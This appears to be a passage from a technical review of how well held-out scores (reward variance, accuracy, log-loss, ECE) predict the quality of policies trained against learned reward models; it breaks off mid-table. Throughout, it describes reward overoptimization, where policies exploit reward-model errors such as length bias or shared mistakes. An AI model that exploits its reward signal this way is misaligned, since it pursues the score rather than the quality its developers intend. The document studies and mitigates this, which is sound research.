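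They built a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold rewards by 0.001 on half of the policy-training prompts. It still ranked the responses to each prompt perfectly, but it gave almost no signal on the scaled-down half. To put all the reward models on one scale, they divided each model's rewards by the standard deviation of its rewards over 5,000 responses, ten to each of 500 prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
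|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then optimized the policy against each reward model with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The experiment used two responses per prompt, so this difference is the margin between their rewards. They ran each setting three times, and each run went through the prompts three times.

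The perfectly accurate but shrunken reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, optimizing one learned reward model even raised the gold reward faster than optimizing the gold reward directly. But with longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could start to fall. The accurate models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy. A developer who limits the number of updates might therefore prefer a different reward model from one who limits KL divergence.

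Razin and colleagues also measured how well each property predicted the gain in gold reward after the first epoch, about half a pass over the prompts. The table gives rank correlations across the six reward models and includes repeats with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. The last column is for the average of reward variance, on-policy accuracy and off-policy accuracy.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
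|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.71 | 0.20 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.31 | 0.54 | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.09 | 0.37 | −0.77 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.60 | 0.71 |

Reward variance predicted the gain better than on-policy accuracy did in only two of the five experiments. Each correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on six reward models. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, the five trained models rank in the same order by reward variance and by on-policy accuracy, so they can't show which of the two matters. The evidence that accuracy alone is not enough comes largely from the sixth model, which no ordinary training run would produce.

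Razin and colleagues made a more realistic comparison by using four public reward models to train six policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the four, produced the largest gold gain for four of the policies. Other reward models did best for the remaining two. The best choice varied with the policy, as the theory predicts, but some of the differences were within the variation between runs.

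RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies and was the least accurate on their responses. It produced the largest gains in training reward but never the largest gain in gold reward. On a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B policy, for example, it raised the training reward by 0.90 and the gold reward by 0.27, while another reward model raised the gold reward by 0.32. High variance moves a policy faster toward responses the reward model scores highly, even when their gold reward is low.

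### High initial variance can also lead to a standstill

Reward variance changes during training, so its initial value can mislead even without ranking errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and three bad ones −1 each. The initial policy produces the best response 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50% of the time. The initial reward variance is 0.82 under the true rewards, but only 0.19 if a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 too.

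The reward model with the error still led to the best response sooner. Under the true rewards, the policy first learned to write the mediocre response almost every time, so the reward variance fell to nearly zero and progress nearly stopped. The wrong reward steered the policy away from the mediocre response from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large when the best response is rare enough initially.

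They therefore proposed a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking mistake if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average reward, since training is unlikely to reinforce such a response. In experiments with 13 public reward models and four policies, this version usually predicted gold gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4. They normalized the rewards in every training batch, so differences in overall scale cannot explain the weak correlations.

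### What this means for log-loss

Wider margins raise reward variance, but they can make log-loss worse. In the example above, one checkpoint ranks 70% of pairs correctly with margins of 0.85, and a later one from the same run ranks 72% correctly with margins of 2. The earlier checkpoint has the lower log-loss, 0.611 compared with 0.687. If margins between the policy's own responses have the same sizes, the reward variance is 0.36 for the earlier checkpoint and 2.0 for the later one. With unnormalized rewards, the later checkpoint would produce gradients more than twice as large, so choosing by log-loss would select the checkpoint that trains the policy more slowly.

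This is an inference from the theorem. Razin and colleagues did not select checkpoints by log-loss or compare checkpoints from one run. Their preliminary experiments also give a reason to doubt it, because multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change the trends they had found. They suggest that when the reward variance is low, noise dominates the estimated gradient, and larger rewards amplify that noise too. Their optimizer, Adam, also divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a uniform change in scale. The main remaining effect of larger rewards is to weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

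Dividing each checkpoint's rewards by their standard deviation removes the conflict in this example. Both checkpoints then have margins of the same size, and the later one is still more accurate. Temperature scaling has a similar effect. It sets the margins to 0.85 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.94 for the later one, and the recalibrated log-losses are 0.611 and 0.593. The later checkpoint then has both the lower log-loss and the higher reward variance.

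How the developer calculates that standard deviation matters. Razin and colleagues pooled responses to different prompts, so their standard deviation included differences in average reward between prompts. After this normalization, the total variance is 1, and the reward variance is the share of it that lies within prompts. For the gold reward, that share is about a quarter. A reward model could therefore have low reward variance after normalization just because it adds very different constants to the rewards for different prompts. Those constants do not affect its accuracy or log-loss, but they would make pooled normalization shrink all its margins.

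One of the Pythia-1B repeats avoids this problem by dividing each model's rewards by the square root of its average variance within prompts, so all six reward models start with the same average variance. In this repeat, the original measure of reward variance predicted the gold gain slightly less well, and on-policy accuracy predicted it better. We would expect this if part of the original effect came from scale, but six reward models are too few to establish that.

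The shrunken gold model has normal margins on half the prompts and tiny ones on the other half, so scaling every reward by a single constant cannot correct it, but GRPO's normalization within each group can. With GRPO, the shrunken model would give the same advantages as the gold reward, except for the effect of a small constant that software often adds to avoid dividing by zero. Its slowness should therefore largely disappear. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only with the four public reward models, so this prediction is untested.

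The spacing between rewards can still affect training speed under GRPO. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) adjust the rewards in each group to maximize their variance within fixed limits, without changing their mean or reversing their order. This moves almost all of the rewards to the limits. With equally likely responses and limits of 0 and 4, rewards of 1, 1.8, 2.2 and 3 become 0, 0, 4 and 4. The advantages change from about −1.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.4 to −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the two middle responses affect the policy update much more. Yang and colleagues report faster training than with ordinary GRPO. The improvement must come from the changed spacing between the rewards rather than their larger scale. The adjusted rewards would be poor probability estimates, and their log-loss would not indicate their effect on training speed.

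### Similar accuracy, different results in video generation

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that reward models with nearly the same accuracy can produce different results after GRPO-style training. Their reward models score generated videos. Annotators marked each video as passing or failing on faults such as distorted bodies and impossible motion. The researchers trained the standard version only on pairs of one passing and one failing video. They trained another version on pairs of passing videos as well, treating these as ties with a target probability of one half.

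They used each reward model to train the video generator HunyuanVideo and scored the results with two outside measures, one for how realistic people look and one for motion quality.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Realism of people | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Ties between passing videos | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
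| Ties between passing and between failing videos | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

Ties between passing videos brought the scores of good videos closer together, so the highest-scoring videos in a group got smaller advantages. Lian and colleagues argue that this kept the generator from copying a few videos with inflated scores. Ties between failing videos didn't help, probably because two failing videos can be bad to very different degrees. In this case, less spread among good outputs went with better results, so a developer can't simply choose the reward model whose scores vary most.

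Lian and colleagues added a loss term that trained their reward model to classify each video as passing or failing. Accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.3%, while motion quality after policy training fell from 0.330 to 0.115. They blame the average margin between passing and failing videos, which shrank from 3.72 to 2.97. But their training method divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a uniform reduction in margins could not have caused the drop in quality. A change in how the scores were spread among similar videos is a more likely cause.

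They don't report how much results vary between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They report accuracy and average margin but not log-loss, so we can't tell whether log-loss would have identified the better reward model.

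## Which scores predict results when a stronger model stands in for human judgement?

To learn whether a held-out score predicts policy quality, researchers must optimize a policy against each of many reward models, then judge the resulting policies. Human judgements on that scale are expensive, so most experiments use a stronger "gold" reward model instead. In these experiments, accuracy usually predicts policy quality moderately well, and expected calibration error (ECE) hardly predicts it at all. The few tests of log-loss are small and have produced conflicting results.

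### How the gold-reward design works

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold standard. They generated pairs of responses with a policy and always labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept 10,000 for validation. They then optimized a policy against each small model, using best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward throughout.

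Using a stronger "gold" model to label pairs makes the labels cheap and removes their noise, so accuracy on the held-out pairs is agreement with the gold ranking. But like majority labels, these labels don't record how strong each preference is, so the small models trained on them become overconfident. After their experiments, Gao and colleagues corrected for this with temperature scaling, fitted to labels that carried the gold model's probabilities. They expected that rescaling the rewards would have made little difference to their PPO runs.

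The gold reward rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves fit

gold reward = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

gold reward = d(α − β ln d) for PPO,

where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the gain erodes. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. Larger reward models had a smaller β. In PPO, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, so small and large reward models were about equally useful at first and differed mainly in how long they stayed useful. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

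A gold reward model also makes mistakes. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge" at n = 10, which had a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked a description of a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than for the correct answer. If the learned and gold models share an error, the experiment counts exploiting that error as an improvement. Gao and colleagues give such correlations between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to human judgement.

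### Does log-loss predict the gold reward?

Gao and colleagues expected two reward models with equal validation loss to perform equally well under optimization, even if one was small and trained on many comparisons and the other was large and trained on few. If so, a developer could compare such different models by log-loss alone. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained reward models with many combinations of size and data, and compared validation loss with the gold reward after best-of-1,000 sampling. They describe the result as weak evidence for their hypothesis.

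Gao and colleagues also compared training for more epochs with training on more data. After one epoch on 2,000 comparisons, validation loss was 0.686, barely below the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 50%. Training on them for four epochs reduced it only to 0.684 and didn't change the gold reward. One epoch on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, and the gold reward was much higher. Log-loss predicted the outcome here, but the test was easy because they had chosen amounts of data on either side of a threshold of roughly 2,000 comparisons, below which their reward models learned almost nothing. They also don't compare log-loss with accuracy, which might have predicted the gold reward just as well.

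Above the threshold, more data generally led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found an explicit law only for the effect of reward model size, not for the effect of data.

Candidates for selection often differ much less than these reward models did. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five 44-million-parameter reward models for five epochs each, varying only the random seed. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard. The validation losses differed slightly, but they did not predict which models would lead to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. The model with the highest loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

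Five reward models are too few to measure a correlation, but log-loss would probably miss such differences. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, so most of the selected responses came from the top 0.01% of the reward model's ranking. On average, 1,000 random held-out pairs contain only 0.2 such responses, so log-loss and accuracy on those pairs would barely reflect how the model scores them.

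Coste and colleagues' remedy was to use all five reward models instead of choosing one. They tried three ways of combining the rewards: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. With the lowest reward, a response can get an inflated score only if all five models overrate it.

In best-of-n sampling, all three methods improved the final gold reward over the average for single reward models, by about 30% with clean training labels and about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious methods did not. In PPO, the cautious methods needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's quality.

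Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well in most cases. A developer could use less compute by building an ensemble from checkpoints of a single training run, but those checkpoints would probably share more errors than models trained with different seeds. Coste and colleagues did not test this.

Log-loss also did not predict policy quality in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which compares several methods of learning rewards from preferences on 12 simulated control tasks. The methods differed markedly in held-out log-likelihood, which is log-loss with the sign reversed, but the resulting policies performed similarly. These policies learned from fixed data sets instead of from their own attempts, which may limit how much a better reward model can help.

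### Accuracy in 90 pairings of reward models

Wen and colleagues, whose model of random errors led to the arcsine relation above, tested accuracy on a larger scale. They fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairings. This follows the gold-reward design, but the gold model was no larger than the others, and in half the pairings it had the noisier training labels.

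They measured the outcome with the normalized drop ratio,

(gold reward after optimizing the learned reward − initial gold reward) / (gold reward after optimizing the gold reward − initial gold reward).

A higher ratio is better, despite the name. It is 1 if optimizing the learned reward works as well as optimizing the gold reward directly, and negative if it makes the policy worse. Wen and colleagues optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct with best-of-1,280 sampling and with PPO without a KL penalty, on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench. They measured accuracy by how often a reward model ranked the benchmark's response pairs in the same order as the gold model.

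Accuracy's Spearman rank correlation with the outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to very different results. The 90 pairings reuse the same ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent pairings would.

For choosing a checkpoint, it matters more whether the most accurate candidate produces one of the best policies. Wen and colleagues measured this with the mean reciprocal rank. For each gold model, the score is 1 if the most accurate of the nine candidates led to the best policy, 1/2 if it led to the second best, and so on. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for PPO, while a random choice would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy is much better than choosing at random, but it often misses the best candidate.

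Spearman correlation and mean reciprocal rank can move in opposite directions. When Wen and colleagues repeated the PPO experiment with different KL penalties, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.05 increased the correlation from 0.48 to 0.67 but reduced the reciprocal rank from 0.52 to 0.40. Accuracy thus predicted the overall order better but the winner less well. The correlation of 0.48 without a penalty is also well below the 0.61 in the main experiment, so differences of this size may partly be noise.

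Wen and colleagues varied their reward models in two other ways. They trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same data, and they trained ten models on growing shares of the data, from one tenth to all of it. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for the second group, possibly because those models were so similar. This is discouraging for checkpoint selection, because models trained on growing shares of one data set resemble checkpoints from a run's first epoch.

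### Why ECE failed, and what that implies for log-loss

Wen and colleagues also compared several scores using five sampled responses to each prompt, which make ten pairs. The table shows each score's Spearman correlation with the outcome.

| Score | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation with the gold rewards | 0.66 | 0.69 |
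| ξ, a rank correlation with the gold rewards | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| ECE | 0.17 | 0.06 |

ECE was also poor at picking the best reward model. Its mean reciprocal rank for best-of-n sampling was 0.36, close to the 0.31 expected from a random choice.

The way the reward models differed may explain much of this. Reversing more training labels makes a reward model less accurate, but it also trains the model to predict less extreme probabilities. ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, which need not change as the labels get worse. For example, a model that is 85% confident and right 85% of the time has the same ECE as one that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time. Confidence also mattered less with these optimizers, because neither best-of-n sampling nor PPO without a KL penalty depends much on the scale of the rewards.

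Log-loss and the Brier score would not necessarily fail in the same way, because they also measure how well a reward model separates good responses from bad ones. Suppose one reward model always gives the response it scores higher a probability of 0.8 and agrees with the gold model on 80% of pairs, while a second always gives a probability of 0.7 and agrees on 90%. The first has the better ECE (0 compared with 0.20), but the second, more accurate model has the better log-loss (0.44 compared with 0.50) and Brier score (0.13 compared with 0.16).

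Extreme overconfidence could still make ordinary log-loss misleading, as it did for the hypothetical checkpoint B, but recalibration would correct for that. Wen and colleagues didn't test log-loss, recalibrated log-loss or the Brier score, so their results are not evidence against those scores. The closest score they tested is the Pearson correlation, which depends on the spacing of the rewards but not on their overall scale. It predicted the outcome about as well as the rank-based scores, which suggests the spacing added little useful information in this experiment.

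### Which held-out pairs make accuracy informative?

The choice of held-out pairs can matter more than the choice of score. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward and drew the preferred and rejected responses from different parts of this ranking. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the pairs compared highly ranked responses with middling ones, and predicted best-of-n results best when they compared middling responses with poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so distinctions among good responses matter more. The best-of-n result is harder to explain, because at n = 1,280 almost all the selected responses come from the very top of the learned ranking.

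Four language models supplied the test responses. Those from the policy that would later be optimized gave the highest correlation for PPO (0.65) but the lowest for best-of-n sampling (0.64).

The topic of the prompts also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on the other categories correlated at 0.24 to 0.34 with those results. PPO didn't show this pattern, and accuracy and results within mathematics correlated at only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that during PPO, training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's responses to others.

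With a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was usually better than having more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But sorting five responses takes more human comparisons than ranking a pair. When Wen and colleagues simulated noisy labelers and fixed the number of comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n sampling, though the benefit of adding more diminished quickly when there were few comparisons. The extra responses made no significant difference for PPO.

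Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building a test set. They evaluated 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where the correctness of the final answer can serve as the true reward. For each reward model they measured what they call the degree of overoptimization,

γ = ∫ |f − g| / ∫ f,

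where f is the gain in quality when the true reward picks the response, g is the gain when the reward model picks it, and the integrals run over the KL range up to n = 1,024. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so they looked for cheaper test sets whose scores would track it.

The table shows how closely scores on six of these test sets tracked γ, measured by r², for two policies. "Strict" scoring gives a reward model credit for a problem only if it scores every correct solution above every incorrect one, while pairwise scoring counts each correct-incorrect pair separately.

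| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | Pairwise | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | Pairwise | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a random model | Pairwise | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by random models | Strict | 0.92 | 0.74 |
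| Three by random models | Three by random models | Pairwise | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three by random models | Three by random models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The pairs in the first row come from RewardBench, and accuracy on them was almost unrelated to γ. One problem is that a reward model can often distinguish the solutions without checking the mathematics. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written ones. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAssistant ranked 95% of these pairs correctly, but only 20% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step. In best-of-64 sampling with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, the answers this reward model selected were correct 26% of the time, the lowest rate of all 14 reward models. The highest was 56%.

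Changing only the style of a solution was much less useful than collecting solutions from several models. Kim and colleagues found similar benefits from varied responses on programming tasks. In a small test on safety, scores on the varied test set had a rank correlation above 0.6 with best-of-16 results, but r² was not significant.

A test set that tracks γ closely may not be the best predictor of final quality. One test set had an r² of almost 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO results, while another tracked γ less closely but reached more than 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the optimizers. They measure γ with best-of-n sampling, which depends on whether the top response is right. PPO updates the policy using many responses, so consistent rewards across all of them may matter more than a perfect top choice. In line with this, strict scoring tracked γ better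 than pairwise scoring, but was less closely related to PPO results than to best-of-n results. Kim and colleagues recommend using γ to check a test set, but not as the only goal when designing one.

γ measures how much of the possible gain a reward model misses, not only overoptimization. A reward model that picks no better than chance has a γ of about 1 even if quality never falls during optimization. γ also averages over many values of n, while a developer needs to know the quality at one stopping point.

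The PPO comparison is weak evidence for a difference between test sets. For MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, it covers only ten reward models, and the policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of 500 problems, each with a standard error of about two points. The difference between r² values of 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance.

### Policies trained against successive checkpoints

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to actual checkpoint selection in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They saved reward models after different numbers of training steps and used them to train three small T5 language models with PPO. The task was to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They then scored the trained language models with other reward models, which they describe as independent and highly accurate.

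| Task | Training steps | Accuracy of the checkpoints | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

On all three tasks, checkpoints with moderate accuracy produced the best policies. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting. They also found that, for relevance and completeness, rewards from the checkpoints that produced the best policies varied more than rewards from the most accurate checkpoints, but for factuality they varied less. Reward variance, which can affect training speed, therefore doesn't explain all three results in the same way.

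The judges are the main weakness of this experiment, because they were barely more accurate than the best checkpoints. If a judge classifies 70% of texts correctly and its errors are random, a true difference of 10 points between two policies shrinks to 4 points. If its errors are systematic, the judge could rank the worse policy higher.

Chen and colleagues used one random seed, evaluated the policies at regular intervals and plotted the best results. Even if accuracy made no difference, the best of many noisy results would more often come from one of the less accurate reward models than from the most accurate one. They also stopped a run when the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy exceeded 20. Some reward models may have pushed the policy past this limit in fewer updates, so the runs may differ in length as well as in reward quality.

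The relevance and factuality models also differ from the reward models discussed so far because they classify text. The settings list a fixed reward for each class, such as 0.3 for relevant text and −0.3 for irrelevant text. The policy's reward therefore doesn't depend on how confident the classifier is, so the experiment couldn't show whether better probabilities help.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies reward models that are language models: they read two stories and write a verdict on which is better. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, which matched 79% of held-out vote-based labels. Smaller judges were trained on its verdicts and then used to train policies through online direct preference optimization (DPO). In this method, the policy repeatedly writes two new responses to a prompt and is updated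 to make the one the judge prefers more likely relative to the other.

Some intermediate checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned in writing before giving its verdict, trained better policies than later, more accurate checkpoints. Training raised the judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but the benefit to the policy depended on when the policy's training stopped. The policy trained against the fully trained judge reached a peak Elo rating of 803, calculated from the gold model's verdicts. By step 460 its rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained against the same judge before the judge had any training.

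Judges that reasoned were also more accurate at every size than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges led to higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold model is a verdict-only judge trained in the same way, so shared errors may have favoured them. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Shared errors are a less serious problem when comparing checkpoints, because the checkpoints all came from the same kind of judge. But that comparison covers only one size of judge and tests accuracy on human-written stories, not the policy's.

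### The experiments compared

The table includes the scores each study compared with the quality of an optimized policy.

| Study | What varied between reward models | Scores tested | Optimizer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Size, amount of data, epochs | Log-loss | Best-of-n | Weak evidence that equal loss means equal robustness |
| Coste and colleagues | Random seed | Log-loss | Best-of-n | Small differences in loss did not predict overoptimization |
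| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | Method of learning rewards | Log-loss | Offline reinforcement learning | Large differences in loss, similar policies |
| Wen and colleagues, main test | Share of reversed labels | Accuracy | Best-of-n and PPO | Correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO |
| Wen and colleagues, five responses | Share of reversed labels | Accuracy, ECE, rank correlations | Best-of-n and PPO | Accuracy 0.66 and 0.67, ECE 0.17 and 0.06 |
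| Kim and colleagues | Unrelated public models | Accuracy on 16 test sets | Best-of-n and PPO | r² with γ between 0.01 and 0.94, depending on the test set |
| Chen and colleagues | Training steps | Accuracy | PPO | Moderately accurate checkpoints did best, according to weak judges |
| Raychev and colleagues | Training steps, size, type of judge | Accuracy | Online DPO | Some intermediate checkpoints did better than later, more accurate ones |

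## Which scores predict results with real policies and human voters?

A gold reward model can share errors with the reward models it is used to judge. A stronger test is to train a real policy with each reward model, then either have people compare the policies or score them on tasks with known answers. Few researchers have done this. Their results suggest that accuracy separates bad reward models from decent ones, but poorly predicts which of several decent ones will train the best policy.

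### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) first measured how well reward models predicted 16,038 existing Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 leading language models. They then trained a policy with each of nine reward models, put the policies on the site for six days and collected 12,190 new votes.

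They trained the policies with an offline version of DPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one in a pair, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for every reward model, so the nine training sets differed only in how the reward models ordered the responses.

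The table gives each reward model's accuracy on the existing votes, the Arena score of its policy, and a Brier score for rankings of whole language models.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Brier score for model rankings | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.07 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.10 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.20 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.20 | 1200 |
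| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.10 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.11 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.07 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.20 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.14 | 1172 |

With a gap of 44 points between the best and worst policies, voters would prefer the best policy's answer about 56% of the time. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement.

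Of the seven measures that Frick and colleagues calculated from the existing votes, accuracy predicted the Arena scores best. The correlation, calculated from the table, is 0.71, but with only nine reward models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Much of the correlation also comes from the two Athene models, which share a developer, and it drops to 0.28 without them.

The experiment favoured accuracy, because the votes used to measure it came from the same website as the votes on the policies. Frick and colleagues also tested how often the reward models preferred correct answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. These results predicted the Arena scores less well than the votes did, although mathematics was the most useful subject. Adjusting the Arena scores for the style of the answers made the measures based on votes slightly less predictive, but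 did not affect how well those based on correctness predicted the scores.

Answer length is one reason to be careful with accuracy on votes. A baseline that favours longer answers predicted 59.8% of the votes correctly, which was better than three of the nine reward models. It was right on only 6.1% of the votes that the shorter answer won.

Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the Arena scores better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues standardized the accuracies within each of six categories, including coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and then compared the reward models by their accuracy at different points between their worst and best categories. The correlation with Arena scores was highest, at 0.80, near the worst category. They suggest that a policy can exploit any kind of prompt on which its reward model is weak. This is plausible, but they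 tried many points on nine reward models, so part of the improvement may be luck.

The design also limits what we can learn from the experiment about log-loss and calibration. Each reward model only chose which responses went into the pairs, so the size of its margins did not affect the policy's training. An overconfident reward model and a well-calibrated one with the same ranking would have produced identical training sets. In offline DPO, the reward model also never scores responses from the updated policy, which leaves less room for overoptimization. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need a reward model with different properties.

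### A Brier score for rankings of language models

The Brier score in the table measures predictions about pairs of language models, not pairs of responses like the Brier score defined earlier. Frick and colleagues took it from Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark for language models. The reward model's preferences over all the answers imply a ranking of the 20 language models and a probability that any one ranks above any other. The score compares these probabilities with the human ranking.

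Random mistakes on single responses mostly cancel out in the ranking of language models, because each model was in about 1,600 comparisons. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models but tied for the best Brier score. The policy trained with it ranked near the bottom.

Across the nine reward models, this Brier score has a correlation of about −0.06 with the Arena scores. Lower Brier scores are better, so a useful predictor would have a strongly negative correlation. Rank correlations between the reward models' rankings of the 20 language models and the human ranking predicted the Arena scores almost as poorly. In a summary of the benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to judge reward models that will rank individual responses, as in training, and rank correlation to judge those that will compare whole language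 models. They did not test the per-pair Brier score, so the near-zero correlation is not evidence against it.

### Seventeen reward models and PPO

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, measures accuracy on prepared pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Among the top reward models that Frick and colleagues tested, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower Arena scores.

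*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. On most prompts, a random guess among the four responses would be right 25% of the time. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues compared these scores with best-of-n results by using 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per question on seven benchmarks. The responses came from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers deliberately picked a fairly weak model because stronger ones answered more of the questions correctly in most of their 16 attempts, so the reward models' choices made less difference. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it chose.

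They then trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT. The table groups the reward models by how they were built. The last two columns give average scores on benchmark tasks, and the tasks differ somewhat between best-of-n and PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
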